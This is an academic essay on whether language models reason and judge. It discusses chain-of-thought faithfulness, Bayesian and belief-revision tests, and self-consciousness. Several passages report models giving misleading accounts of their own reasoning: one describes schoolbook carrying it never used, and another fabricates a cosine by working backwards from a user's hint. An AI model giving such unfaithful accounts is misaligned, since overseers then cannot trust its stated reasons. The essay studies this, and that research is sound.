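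To find out whether a model's stated reasons affect its answer, researchers have to change its chain of thought. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) describes four tests that Tamera Lanham and colleagues published in 2023. They made the model answer early, inserted mistakes into the chain, paraphrased it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. Having a chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on a set of algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Filler didn't improve the answers, so extra computing time alone didn't explain the benefit on harder problems. On most tasks, larger models depended less on their chains than smaller ones did.

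A model may have used the chain even if it gives the same answer without it. A student who knows the factors of 1,001 by heart may still work them out on paper and rely on that work, even though she would give the same answer from memory if someone took the paper away. Inserting a mistake into the chain is a better test, because a model that is using the chain should carry the mistake into its answer. This test isn't decisive either, since a careful reasoner would notice the mistake and correct it.

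How much a chain of thought reveals also seems to depend on whether the model needs it to reach its answer. Researchers at METR found in 2025 that when a hint was so complicated that the model had to work through it in writing, the chain of thought nearly always showed that the model had used the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable ordinary models, but the study used only hints about what the user believed.

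Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues trained small models to solve mazes by first writing out the steps of a search. Some models learned from steps that belonged to different mazes, and they did about as well as the others. So intermediate text can help a model without its meaning mattering in the way a reader would expect. The models were small and the task was artificial, and the mistakes that Lanham and colleagues inserted did change a large model's answers on some tasks. Still, intermediate text that causes a model to give the right answer may not be an argument for that answer.

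The models in most of these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages may not hold for current ones. In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) describes more recent research by Gurnee and colleagues, which identified an internal workspace in Claude models that handles much of the processing for problems with several steps. Some of this processing happens before the model produces any text. Sekatskaya regards this processing as functionally similar to human deliberation. If she is right, a chain of thought may be more like notes taken while thinking than the thinking itself, so it could be incomplete without being false.

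### How Claude added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compared a model's explanation with its computation. They traced which internal features of Claude 3.5 Haiku affected which others as it added 36 and 59, and checked the result by suppressing some of the features. The model used two routes at once. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other determined from the last digits, 6 and 9, that the sum must end in 5. Together these gave 95.

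When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to get 9, which is the method children learn at school. That method is correct, but the model hadn't used it. The model had probably learned to explain addition from people's written explanations, and had learned to add separately, by being trained to get sums right.

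In the addition case, unlike in the experiments with hints, the model wrote no steps before its answer and gave its explanation only when asked. If it has no access to how it adds, its explanation is a guess. This case doesn't show that a chain of thought written before an answer is just as disconnected from the answer.

Another of their examples comes closer to that. They asked the model to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and told it that the user had got 4. The model couldn't work out the cosine. The tracing showed that it divided the user's 4 by 5 and wrote down about 0.8 as the cosine, then multiplied by 5 to get 4. A reader would think the model had calculated the answer from the cosine, but it had worked backwards from the user's answer. The same could happen with 1,001 if a system settled on "Yes" first and then wrote down whichever divisors would support it.

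### People misreport their reasons too

The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often can't report why they do things. In one study, they asked shoppers to choose the best of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it could have affected their choice.

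Nisbett and Wilson also discuss an older experiment by Norman Maier that closely resembles the ones with planted hints. Participants had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and set a cord swinging, as if by accident. Many then solved the problem within a minute, but most didn't mention the hint when they explained how they had thought of the solution. One, a psychology professor, described picturing monkeys swinging through trees.

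Nisbett and Wilson thought people explain their own behavior largely by using common ideas about why anyone would act that way. Observers who only heard about an experiment often gave the same explanations as its participants. Their account also fits the model that described carrying the 1. So a mismatch between stated and real reasons can't by itself show that a system doesn't reason, unless it also shows that Maier's participants didn't.

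People can bring their decisions into line with the reasons they give. In Uhlmann and Cohen's research, participants who committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicants' sex did not favour the male applicant. A system might do something similar within one reply by writing down which divisors it needs to try and then trying them. But a shopper who learns that position affects her choices can also watch for the effect later, in other shops and with other goods. A model ordinarily can't change its later behaviour in this way unless its developers train it again.

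Buckner (2026), in *Chains-of-Thought, Inner Speech, and Artificial Epistemic Agency*, similarly compares chains of thought with inner speech, the words people say to themselves as they think. In his view, both need interpretation, so neither clearly shows what a conclusion rests on. Both may still help to control what comes next, as when someone tells herself to try 7. He thinks current systems, unlike people, lack epistemic feelings and don't lastingly adjust how they infer. He sees these gaps more as ambitious targets for research in the near future than as limits in principle.

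### Whether the answer would change

A less demanding test is to check what the system's answers respond to, regardless of what it says about itself. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza developed the idea in *Responsibility and Control* (1998) to explain when people are morally responsible for what they do. The mechanism an agent acts from is weakly reasons-responsive if, in at least one possible situation where the same mechanism is at work and she has sufficient reason to do otherwise, she does otherwise for that reason. It is strongly reasons-responsive if she does so in every such situation, which is more than we can expect of anybody. Fischer and Ravizza settled on a standard in between. The mechanism has to recognise reasons in an intelligible pattern, though it may often fail to act on them, and it has to be the agent's own.

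Sekatskaya argues that current reasoning models are weakly reasons-responsive and that this helps to make them agents of a kind. The weak standard is easy to meet, though. A system that withdraws its "Yes" on seeing that 7 × 143 = 1,001 seems to meet it, even if the system would also withdraw a true answer when shown a false multiplication. The intermediate standard would exclude this system because the system doesn't track what counts as a reason.

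We can test the reason given in the reply about 1,001 by asking the system about other numbers. If divisibility by 2, 3 and 5 matters to its answer, it should say "No" about 1,004, 1,011 and 1,025, each of which is divisible by exactly one of them. If nothing else matters, it should say "Yes" about 1,003 and 1,007, which are 17 × 59 and 19 × 53. A system that is right about all five numbers evidently has some other way of testing them, and the stated reason is at best part of the explanation. A system that says "Yes" to every odd number isn't responding to the stated reason at all.

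Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that the stated reason is the system's reason. The depressive's thought about suffering depends on his earlier thought that he was having fun, but he didn't infer one from the other. Failing the test doesn't rule out the stated reason either, since a student may base her answer on her divisions even though she would have given the same answer from memory. The test is good evidence about what an answer depends on, but it doesn't define what it is for an answer to be based on a reason.

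How a system responds to a correction doesn't tell us what its original answer was based on. A student who says 1,001 is prime because her friend did can still correct herself once someone shows her that 7 is a factor. That shows she can reason about primes, but not that she reasoned her way to her first answer. The same is true of a system that withdraws its "Yes" when corrected. To find out what the "Yes" was based on, we would have to remove the user's "I think it is" and ask again, or disable the system's internal check for divisibility by 5 and see whether it still says "Yes" to 1,001 and now says "Yes" to 1,025 as well.

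## How coherent trained systems are, and what that shows

Checking whether a system's answers fit together is easier than finding out what any of them is based on. If a system tells one user that 1,001 is prime and another that 7 × 143 = 1,001, we can see that the answers conflict without tracing the calculation behind either. Researchers have measured this kind of coherence in many models. Their measurements test whether a system's answers meet coherence norms, but they don't establish whether those norms apply to the system.

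Something can meet a norm that doesn't apply to it. If one cell of a spreadsheet holds a probability p and the next always shows 1 − p, the two add up to 1, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should, but that doesn't make the spreadsheet rational. A woman who is 70% sure that it will rain and 60% sure that it won't breaks the same norm, which she can do only because it applies to her.

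The simplest test of coherence is to ask for the probabilities that something will and won't happen, and check that they add up to 100%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that it will rain and a 60% chance that it won't. Joyce showed that credences like these are less accurate than they could be. They also expose her to a Dutch book, a set of bets that together are certain to lose her money. She should think 70 cents a fair price for a bet that pays a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one that pays a dollar if it doesn't. If she buys both, she pays $1.30 and gets back only $1, whether or not it rains. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that anything that works by predicting the next word is bound to make incoherent predictions about the world, so people could exploit it in the same way. Even if this is right, coherence norms could still apply to language models, just as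 they apply to people, who aren't ideally rational either.

Checking whether two answers are consistent tests rationality only if the same believer gave both. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) discuss the proposal that a language model simulates many different authors and has no beliefs apart from theirs. If so, two conflicting answers might just come from two different simulated authors.

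### Learning from evidence

Other tests examine how a model's probabilities change when it receives new information. Bayes' theorem says how much they should change, and it is simplest in terms of odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose that after the words "My favourite author is", a model gives "William Shakespeare" three times the probability of "Jane Austen", so the odds of Shakespeare to Austen are 3 to 1. Suppose it also gives the sentence "I prefer reading social observers" six times as much probability after the speaker has named Austen as after he has named Shakespeare. When that sentence comes before "My favourite author is", the odds should become 3 to 6. If they fall only to 3 to 2, they have changed by a factor of 2 instead of 6.

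Apart from the numbers, this example comes from Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, a paper for a workshop at ICML. They compared the expected and actual changes, measured as logarithms, in 6,460 cases of this sort. They call the correlation between the two the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient. They also calculated the slope, which shows how large the actual changes were compared with the expected ones. In the example it would be about 0.39, and for a perfect Bayesian it would be 1. The table gives results for four of their models:

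| Model (parameters) | Coefficient | Slope | Changes in the right direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (0.14 billion) | 0.477 | 0.351 | 64.4% |
| Llama 3.2 (1.2 billion) | 0.658 | 0.381 | 73.8% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.739 | 0.457 | 74.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 (14.8 billion) | 0.743 | 0.482 | 75.8% |

Across the five model families tested, the coefficient rose with the logarithm of parameter count (r = 0.906). Every model changed its probabilities too little, and even the largest moved them in the wrong direction about a quarter of the time. The coefficient alone doesn't show that the changes were too small, because a model whose changes were always half the expected size would still have a perfect correlation. The choice of measure may explain why an earlier study by Fluri and colleagues, which measured errors rather than correlation, found no improvement in Bayesian consistency from GPT-3.5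 to GPT-4.

The test assumes that the probability a model gives a piece of text measures how strongly the model believes it, and Imran and colleagues admit that this is uncertain. A model can predict that someone will name Jane Austen without believing anything about novels. The models they tested also had no training beyond pre-training, and Hofweber and colleagues think such models have no beliefs. If that is right, the study shows models coming closer to meeting a norm that doesn't apply to them.

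Even a perfect predictor of text might not do well on this test. The likelihoods come from passages that name the author before the remark about social observers, and the new odds come from passages that name the author after it. If Austen's admirers usually name her first and Shakespeare's usually describe their tastes first, a model that predicted both kinds of passage perfectly would give probabilities that violate Bayes' theorem.

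Background beliefs complicate any Bayesian test, because two rational thinkers with different background beliefs can respond differently to the same observation. Hase and colleagues illustrate this with the puzzle of whether seeing a green apple supports the claim that all ravens are black. If every raven seen so far were black and only one object in the world remained unobserved, learning that it was a green apple would prove the claim, but if billions of objects remained, the apple would be almost no evidence for it. Imran and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing a model with its own likelihoods, but a model with absurd likelihoods could then score perfectly.

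### Giving up a belief

The AGM theory of belief revision, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, sets out how a rational person should respond to information that contradicts their beliefs. Suppose Mia believes that Anna is in Rome and that Ben has a cat, then learns that Anna isn't in Rome. According to AGM, she should accept this and make her beliefs consistent again. As *Study on Quantitative Dynamic Epistemic Logic for Belief Revision* (2026) explains, she should also believe nothing beyond her old beliefs, the new one and what follows from them. *From Doyle to AGM* (2026) describes the guiding idea as minimal change, so Mia should keep believing that Ben has a cat.

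*AGM-Bench*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, tested how seven language models revise their beliefs in 2,400 artificial scenarios. The models included o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, which were trained to reason at length. All seven usually accepted the new information and avoided contradictions, but they regularly changed more than they needed to, including unrelated beliefs. When they had to make several revisions in a row, they kept retracted information and gave up beliefs that the new evidence didn't affect. The reasoning models handled a single revision better than the ordinary chat models but got worse faster over a series.

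In Mia's case, such a system might agree that Anna isn't in Rome but later reason as if she were, or it might stop saying that Ben has a cat. This is worse than adding a careless sentence, because it shows the correction didn't have the right effect on the rest of what the system says.

A system shouldn't always accept new information, though. *From Doyle to AGM* reports the criticism that the theory requires accepting whatever comes in, so a system that believed every user's latest claim about Anna would satisfy the theory. An earlier test, *Belief Revision* (2024), avoids rewarding this by averaging accuracy on cases where a model should change its view with accuracy on cases where it shouldn't. A model that always changed its view would get 100% on the first and 0% on the second, for a score of 50%. *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (2026) also considers information that a model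 should ignore altogether.

AGM also doesn't record why someone believes something. *From Doyle to AGM* points out that it doesn't distinguish between beliefs derived from other beliefs and beliefs that weren't. If Mia concluded that the meeting was off only because she thought Anna was in Rome, she should give up that conclusion when she stops believing Anna was there, but AGM would let her keep it. A system could therefore pass a test based on AGM and still fail to respond to reasons.

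This kind of test assumes that the sentences in a scenario become the system's beliefs, at least temporarily. Those sentences may be more like the premises of a puzzle. A student who solves a puzzle about Anna doesn't believe that Anna exists, but we can still criticise the student for forgetting that a premise has changed.

### Stated probabilities and decisions

If a model's stated probabilities are beliefs, its decisions should fit them. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested this on medical diagnosis in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (titled *Do LLMs Act Like Rational Agents?* at ICLR 2026). They gave GPT-5 (with high and with minimal reasoning), DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout tasks on heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and crying in children. For each task, they asked every model for the probability that a patient had a condition, and in a separate conversation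 they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. They sampled 200 patients per task and repeated everything five times.

They didn't assume that the models prioritized any particular outcome, such as avoiding missed diagnoses, but they did require the stated probability to reflect all the information about the patient's condition that influenced the decision. Suppose a model gives 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, then diagnoses it in 40 of them and rules it out in the other 60. If 18 of the 40 turn out to have it, compared with 12 of the 60, the model was using information that its 30% estimate didn't reflect.

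All 16 combinations of model and task failed this requirement. To see how much this mattered, the researchers predicted which patients were ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability together with the decision. Adding the decision reduced the error by about 15% on average for Llama and by 5 or 6% for the others. So the stronger models' decisions contained a little information about who was ill that their stated probabilities left out.

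Their decisions should also move steadily towards those that make sense for an ill patient as the stated probability rises. This clearly happened in 9 of the 16 combinations. In another 6, the evidence was compatible with this pattern but not decisive. In the remaining one, Llama's decisions about fever went against it.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether the models' probabilities were consistent with one another. If a model estimates that 40% of patients of a certain kind smoke, and gives a 30% chance of illness to those who do and 10% to those who don't, it should give 18% to a patient of that kind when it isn't told whether they smoke. The language models made larger errors on this test than a simpler statistical model that the researchers trained on the true probabilities. A model whose decisions matched its probabilities well didn't necessarily do well on this test. Tsujimura,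 Rikters and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, similarly found that consistent beliefs and superficial consistency don't always occur together.

Results can also depend on the kind of decision. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) found that models' decisions about whether to attempt a task were roughly rational, given their own estimates of their chances of success.

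Passing all the decision tests would show only that a model behaves as some rational, or nearly rational, agent with those beliefs would. Yamin and colleagues note that a skilled deceiver could pass too. Bryan Wilder, one of the study's authors, argues in *do llms have beliefs* that we can't identify beliefs without some standard of what a rational agent ought to believe. Davidson thought the same about people. But if we use rationality to find a system's beliefs, a bad result could mean either that its beliefs don't fit together or that it has none. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) makes coherence one of the requirements for counting something inside a model as a belief, but adds that coherence alone is too weak to identify one.

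### Answering the same question again

A rational person can't expect her credence to move in a particular direction. If she is 60% sure today that a train will be late and expects on average to be 80% sure tomorrow, she should be 80% sure already. Statisticians call a sequence that satisfies this condition a martingale.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, tested two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B. They had a model answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, adding each answer to its input but giving it no other new information about the question. In an example with Llama, the average probabilities of the options still shifted over roughly the first five answers, then levelled off. The researchers reduced this drift by giving the model a few answers it had produced separately to the same question, or by fine-tuning it so that its early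 probabilities matched its later ones.

Kim and colleagues suggest that the model has a coherent "true belief" that it can't reach immediately. But the model may just be continuing a pattern, since a list of answers reading C, C, C is likely to continue with another C, whatever the question. The accuracy figures are also evidence against calling the answer it settles on its real belief. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked in the ordinary way, but only 50% when the researchers combined long runs of repeated answers. Accuracy returned to 78% when they began by giving it five of its separate answers.

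Those five answers made the model more stable and more accurate, but they also increased the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy on the same questions from about 0.13 to 0.20. A person can likewise settle firmly on a view with no idea how likely she is to be right.

All the models named in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) reports that training on a Bayesian model's predictions greatly improved how language models applied Bayes' theorem. Tests are also becoming more realistic. *BayesBench* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) tracks how models' beliefs change as evidence arrives over a conversation. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) extends the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient to games and to probabilities that researchers read from a model's internal states. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language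 Models* (2026) compares models' beliefs with their actions in kidney screening, the party game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments.

### One inconsistency, two standards

Even when a model is inconsistent, it can be hard to say whether it has failed. Hofweber and colleagues consider a model pre-trained on ordinary text and then fine-tuned for truthfulness. Some of its training text states that Pluto is a planet, and some states that it isn't. A model that sometimes outputs one claim and sometimes the other reproduces the text well, but its beliefs are inconsistent. It may therefore meet the standard from its pre-training by violating the one from its fine-tuning.

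They think people don't face this conflict, because people learn from the world, which contains no contradictions even when the evidence about it does. To separate the two standards in a model, they propose controlling how coherent the training text is. If a model has seen only consistent text, its inconsistencies can't come from copying and would be failures of rationality.

An earlier experiment shows that "consistent text" needs careful definition. Betz and Richardson, in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning* (2023), trained small models on an artificial language for putting 200 objects in order. The models' degrees of belief were inconsistent after pre-training, even though the researchers had used consistent texts. Betz and Richardson mention voting paradoxes as a possible reason. Suppose three texts rank people by height, from shortest to tallest:

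1. Anna, Ben, Carl
2. Ben, Carl, Anna
3. Carl, Anna, Ben

Each of the three texts is consistent on its own. But Anna is shorter than Ben in two of them, Ben is shorter than Carl in two, and Carl is shorter than Anna in two. A model that followed the majority on each pair would accept all three claims, which can't be true together. For such a model to be consistent, the texts have to be consistent with one another too.

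Betz and Richardson then had the models generate texts expressing their provisional beliefs and trained them further on those texts. This gradually made the models more coherent and helped them adjust related beliefs when they received new evidence. Nobody rewarded the models for truth at this stage, so becoming more coherent doesn't show that a model has acquired truth as its aim.

Hase and colleagues built a larger controlled corpus, partly to separate the two standards. Its 204 million tokens described an imaginary world based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. Some facts made others more probable. For example, where a person studied affected which job they were likely to have. The researchers deliberately included false sentences among the true ones, so they knew how much the text conflicted with itself. They trained an 83-million-parameter language model on the corpus and worked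 out what an ideal Bayesian would conclude from the same text.

The model memorised over 90% of the 100,000 true facts, but its probabilities for related sentences, such as a claim and its negation, didn't obey the laws of probability. In each of 5,000 test cases, the researchers then adjusted some of its parameters to change a single fact, and compared the results with the Bayesian's. In one case, they changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which in this imaginary world made her most likely a politician instead of a Hollywood producer. The model learned the new place of study but didn't change its answer about her job. It also didn't accept the statement that the new sentence was true. When an edit should have changed the answer to a related question like the one about her job, the model gave the new answer only 1% of the time.

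This failure is striking, but it doesn't show which standard the model failed to meet. Hase and colleagues trained it to predict text and didn't fine-tune it for truthfulness, so on Hofweber and colleagues' account it is arational and can't be irrational. Hase and colleagues also say it didn't seem to have learned what words such as "not" and "or" mean. Someone who doesn't understand "not" can accept a sentence and its negation without having contradictory beliefs. Hase and colleagues also point out that it isn't obvious why a few adjustments to a model's parameters should have the same effect as giving it a reason to change its mind.

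Hofweber and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, report that the model's probabilities appeared to reflect how incoherent its training text was. They think this largely supports the view that rational norms influence the model. But we would expect the same pattern from a model that only reproduced its training text.

A better test would use two corpora, one consistent and one inconsistent. Researchers could train a model on each, then fine-tune a copy of each model for truthfulness. If fine-tuning made the model trained on inconsistent text much more coherent, this would suggest that the aim of truth was having an effect. If the model trained on consistent text were still inconsistent, copying contradictions from its corpus couldn't be the reason.

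### People break the same norms

In an experiment published in 1983, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told 142 students about Linda, an outspoken woman of 31 who had studied philosophy and cared about discrimination. They asked which was more probable, that she was a bank teller or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, but 85% chose it. This mistake is called the conjunction fallacy. Some critics think that people take "bank teller" here to mean "bank teller who isn't a feminist". If so, the students' answers may have been coherent.

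If the students did make a mistake, it was irrational, and nobody would conclude from that that norms of probability don't apply to them. Likewise, committing the conjunction fallacy doesn't make a model arational.

But people can usually see a conflict in their beliefs as a problem. Tversky and Kahneman gave another group both the correct argument about Linda and the argument that she resembles a feminist bank teller more than a bank teller. In that group, 65% preferred the argument from resemblance, but in later interviews most participants without statistical training didn't try to defend their mistaken answers.

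People don't always fully revise their beliefs after a correction, either. In a 1994 study by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, participants read about a warehouse fire near a closet that supposedly contained paint and gas cylinders. They later read that the closet had in fact been empty. Many remembered the correction but still referred to the paint and gas when they explained the fire. The models in *AGM-Bench* that kept using retracted information did something similar.

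### When inconsistency suggests that the norms don't apply

A system would look arational if it never corrected the inconsistencies that users pointed out. Suppose it says 1,001 is prime and also says 7 × 143 = 1,001, and a user asks how both can be true. If it keeps repeating both claims, and does the same with every other conflict, there is little reason to think it believes either claim.

Changing an answer wouldn't be enough to count as repair, since a system that gives in to every objection would do that too. The system should also revise related answers to match, and it should keep its answer when a user wrongly claims there is a conflict, for instance by saying that 1,009 can't be prime because it is odd.

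The seven models in *AGM-Bench* did repair some inconsistencies. They usually accepted new information without contradicting themselves, but they often changed beliefs that the information didn't affect, and they had more trouble when they had to make repeated revisions. These results are compatible with the models being subject to coherence norms that they often fail to meet, but also with their having learned how people write after a correction, without having beliefs that the correction could change.

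Refusing to repair one inconsistency can be irrational without being arational. A conspiracy theorist may ignore every contradiction in his theory but still correct himself when his keys aren't in the coat he expected. We think he ought to correct his theory too, because he shows elsewhere that he can correct himself.

If a system had no such ability, interpretationists would have little reason to attribute beliefs to it, so they would call it arational. Hofweber and colleagues might still call it irrational if its developers had fine-tuned it for truthfulness, but they would need to explain how its internal states differ from the conflicting readings of two gauges.

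## How human judgement differs from a system's answer

People also contradict themselves, misreport their reasons and stop checking too early, so these failings don't show that a language model doesn't judge. If a student makes a judgement when she says that 1,001 is prime, and a system that outputs the same words doesn't, something other than performance must distinguish them. Philosophers have suggested several things that she may have and the system may lack. She is in contact with the world, will still be there tomorrow to answer for what she said, knows that she is judging, cares whether she is right, and learned to reason from the people who brought her up. Systems may lack some of these only because of how companies currently build them, but training may be unable to provide others at all.

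### Contact with the world

Anyone who doubts the student's answer can check it by laying out 1,001 coins in seven equal rows. A language model that only continues text can't make this kind of check. It learned about coins, rows and numbers from passages that people wrote, and those passages may be its evidence or may only have caused its present state.

During pre-training, the pages a system is trained on look like mere causes of its later answers. When the training program reaches a page that states 7 × 143 = 1,001, it adjusts the parameters to make those words more probable, and it would do the same with a page that stated 7 × 144 = 1,001. Nobody assesses the page before it has its effect. In McDowell's terms, the page could excuse a later answer but couldn't justify it.

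Children, like trained systems, absorb a lot before they can question it. An adult who is sure that Paris is in France probably can't remember who told her, and she may first have repeated it the way she repeated nursery rhymes. She is entitled to believe it because she has seen maps since and would be astonished by one that put Paris in Spain. So how a sentence first affected a system may matter less than whether the system can question it later. If a user pastes in two web pages, one calling 1,001 prime and the other giving its factors, the system can compare them, and the second page could count as evidence.

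The philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith thought that seeing the world as made up of separate objects is already an achievement of intelligence, and that text leaves out this much earlier step. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains his view in *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI*. She thinks that language models skip this step because people hand them the world "on a silver platter" as text.

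Adding a camera to a model may help less than one would expect. Nagase (2026), in *The Intimate Harmony Between the Intellect and Sensibility*, argues that perceiving something involves telling it apart from its surroundings and attending to it, not just receiving colours and shapes. His example is people wearing goggles that swap left and right. Light reaches their eyes, but what they see no longer changes with their movements in the usual way, and Nagase thinks they are in a real sense blind. A model that only receives pictures from a camera makes no movements that change what it sees. A robot that turns its own camera does make such movements, and so, in a way, does a program that changes a file and reads it again.

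Many current systems can also run code, so they can divide 1,001 by every number from 2 to 31 and find that 7 leaves no remainder. That result doesn't depend on what people have written about 1,001.

M. Beatrice Fazi, a philosopher of computation, would still deny that the system shares our world. In *A Transcendental Philosophy of Large Language Models*, she argues that a language model builds "a world within" from its internal representations, and that an output is true for the model if it coheres with them. In her view, when a model makes up a reference, people see an error because they wanted a statement about their own world, but the model has only continued the text. Denson, in *On the Very Idea of a (Synthetic) Conceptual Scheme*, replies that generative AI acts in "the only world" there is. As Fazi reports his argument, we couldn't recognise a made-up reference as an error unless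 we took the model to be saying something about a world we share with it. Fazi thinks there are three worlds, one for machines, one for humans and a shared one that both would have to construct, as people and visiting aliens might.

If Fazi is right, the answer "1,001 is prime" is a mistake only from our point of view. This is hard to maintain once the system has divided 1,001 by a possible factor and got a remainder of 0, which conflicts with its answer. If it then changes the answer, it does so to fit something outside its own representations. Fazi could reply that the remainder reaches the model as just another token. But a coin reaches a person as nerve signals, and it doesn't follow that her beliefs about the coin should be judged only against those signals.

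We could test whether the system treats the result as evidence by breaking the code. If the program reported that 2 divides 1,001, a careful person would suspect the program. If a system simply repeated the result, the tool would be causing its answer rather than giving it evidence. Either way, contact with the world depends on what engineers connect to a model and how they train it to use the results, so trained systems don't have to lack it. Such contact may not matter much for a question about prime numbers, since a person can answer it without observing anything.

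### Who gave the answer

Brandom's account of claims assumes that whoever makes a claim will be there to answer for it. We know whom to ask when a person makes the claim, but we may not when a language model does. Suppose again that a model answers "Yes" about 1,001 three times in ten and "No" otherwise. If three people ask and one of them gets "Yes", it isn't obvious who or what made the mistake.

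The parameters are one candidate for what holds the opinion, since they stay the same from user to user. But they contain only a tendency to produce each answer a certain proportion of the time. If they produce "Yes" three times in ten when users ask whether 1,001 is prime, one could call this a credence of 0.3 on Hofweber and colleagues' definition. But a person with that credence would tell everyone "Probably not", rather than telling three people in ten "Yes". The same parameters also produce the answers of a careless schoolboy or an expert mathematician if users ask for them, so it is hard to attribute one opinion to the parameters.

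The conversation is a better candidate in one respect, because it contains a definite answer that the system can later defend or take back. But if the system says that 1,001 is prime, the user can usually regenerate the reply and may get "No" instead. If she keeps both versions, there are two conversations with the same beginning and opposite answers. A programmer can also edit the record to include an answer that the system never gave, and the system may well apologise for it.

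A third candidate is the character, such as a helpful assistant with a name and a recognisable manner. A company can replace the model and keep the character. But a character can be loosely defined. A novelist may tell us that her detective is careful, yet there may be no fact about what he thinks of 1,001. Similarly, there may be no fact about what the assistant thinks until the program samples an answer.

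When we criticise a student's factoring, we don't have to choose what the criticism is about, because the same person has a certain level of ability, worked on this problem, and is known to her teacher as careless. With an AI system, "it's bad at primes" is mainly about the parameters, whereas "it stopped checking too early" is about what happened on one occasion. Both can be true, but there may be no single subject that they are both about.

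Memory can connect a system's later answers to its earlier mistakes. If a product saves the note "I said 1,001 was prime, but it is 7 × 11 × 13" and inserts it into later conversations, the system will probably answer correctly. A man with severe amnesia could use a diary in the same way, and we would call the diary his own because he wrote it and lives by it. But the note would work equally well if a programmer gave it to a different company's model. Similarly, a man who read someone else's diary might learn from its author's mistakes, but he would have no reason to apologise for them.

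Long-running agents have more earlier work to be consistent with. One that spends several days on a program might wrongly assume on the first day that 1,001 is prime. When a test fails on the third day, it may trace the failure to that assumption and correct everything that depended on it. This is much closer to what a student ought to do than anything possible in a single reply. But developers can also run many copies of a model on one task with shared files, and then a mistake may belong to one copy or to the whole group.

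Better memory wouldn't stop people from copying a system, because its parameters are numbers in a file. But being copied doesn't seem to undo a judgement. If someone made a perfect duplicate of the student tomorrow, one person would still have answered the question today, and answered it hastily. To make one judgement, a subject only has to last long enough to consider the question and the grounds for an answer together, and a conversation is long enough for that.

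### Knowing that one is judging

Suppose one girl thinks that 7 × 143 = 1,001, and another thinks that a prime has no divisors except 1 and itself. Neither can yet conclude that 1,001 isn't prime, because one person has to think both thoughts together. Immanuel Kant held that experience and knowledge require this kind of unity, which he called the unity of apperception. A thinker has to be able to attach "I think" to each of her thoughts. As Fazi explains, this "I" is a formal condition that anything must meet to know something, not a particular person with a life story.

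Sebastian Rödl, a contemporary philosopher who draws on Kant, argues that every judgement is self-conscious. A Metapsychology review of his book *Self-Consciousness and Objectivity* quotes him as writing that "in judging that things are so, I think it correct so to judge". A student who judges that 1,001 is prime already thinks, in making that judgement, that this is the right answer. She doesn't approve of it in a second thought. That is why we can ask her why she thinks so. If she saw a flash of light, we could ask what caused it, but not what her reason was for seeing it.

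Longuenesse, who reviewed an earlier book by Rödl, explains that he understands self-consciousness as the power to think of oneself *as* oneself. Suppose a woman finds an old exercise in which someone wrongly called 1,001 prime, and she thinks the writer was careless. She wrote it herself at school but doesn't recognise her handwriting. She is thinking about herself without knowing it, so it doesn't occur to her that *she* was careless.

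Matthew Boyle defends a similar view by looking at how we know our own minds. If someone asks the student whether she believes that 1,001 is prime, she considers whether it is prime rather than searching her mind for a belief. Philosophers call this transparency, because she looks through the question about her mind to a question about the world. In *Transparency and reflection*, Boyle (2020) draws on Jean-Paul Sartre to explain how this can give her knowledge of herself. She was already aware of her own view while she was thinking about the number, although she wasn't thinking about herself, and reflection makes this awareness explicit. According to *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge*, Boyle thinks that such self-awareness is essential to the human mind and changes the nature of human cognition as a whole.

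Language models often produce the phrase "I think", but this is weak evidence of self-consciousness because people use the phrase constantly in the text that models learn from. If the awareness Boyle describes is mostly implicit, its absence from a system's descriptions of itself is also weak evidence that the system lacks it.

We could test a system for some of the effects we would expect self-consciousness to have. For example, we could ask it both "Is 1,001 prime?" and "Do you believe that 1,001 is prime?", then give it the factors and see whether both answers change. We could also show it a conflict between two of its own answers and a similar conflict between two strangers' answers. Someone who recognised the first pair as her own would see that she had to change her mind. A system might pass these tests because it had learned how people talk about their beliefs, without being aware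 of any of its own. But most of our evidence that other people are self-conscious also comes from what they say and do.

### Fazi on the unity of a language model

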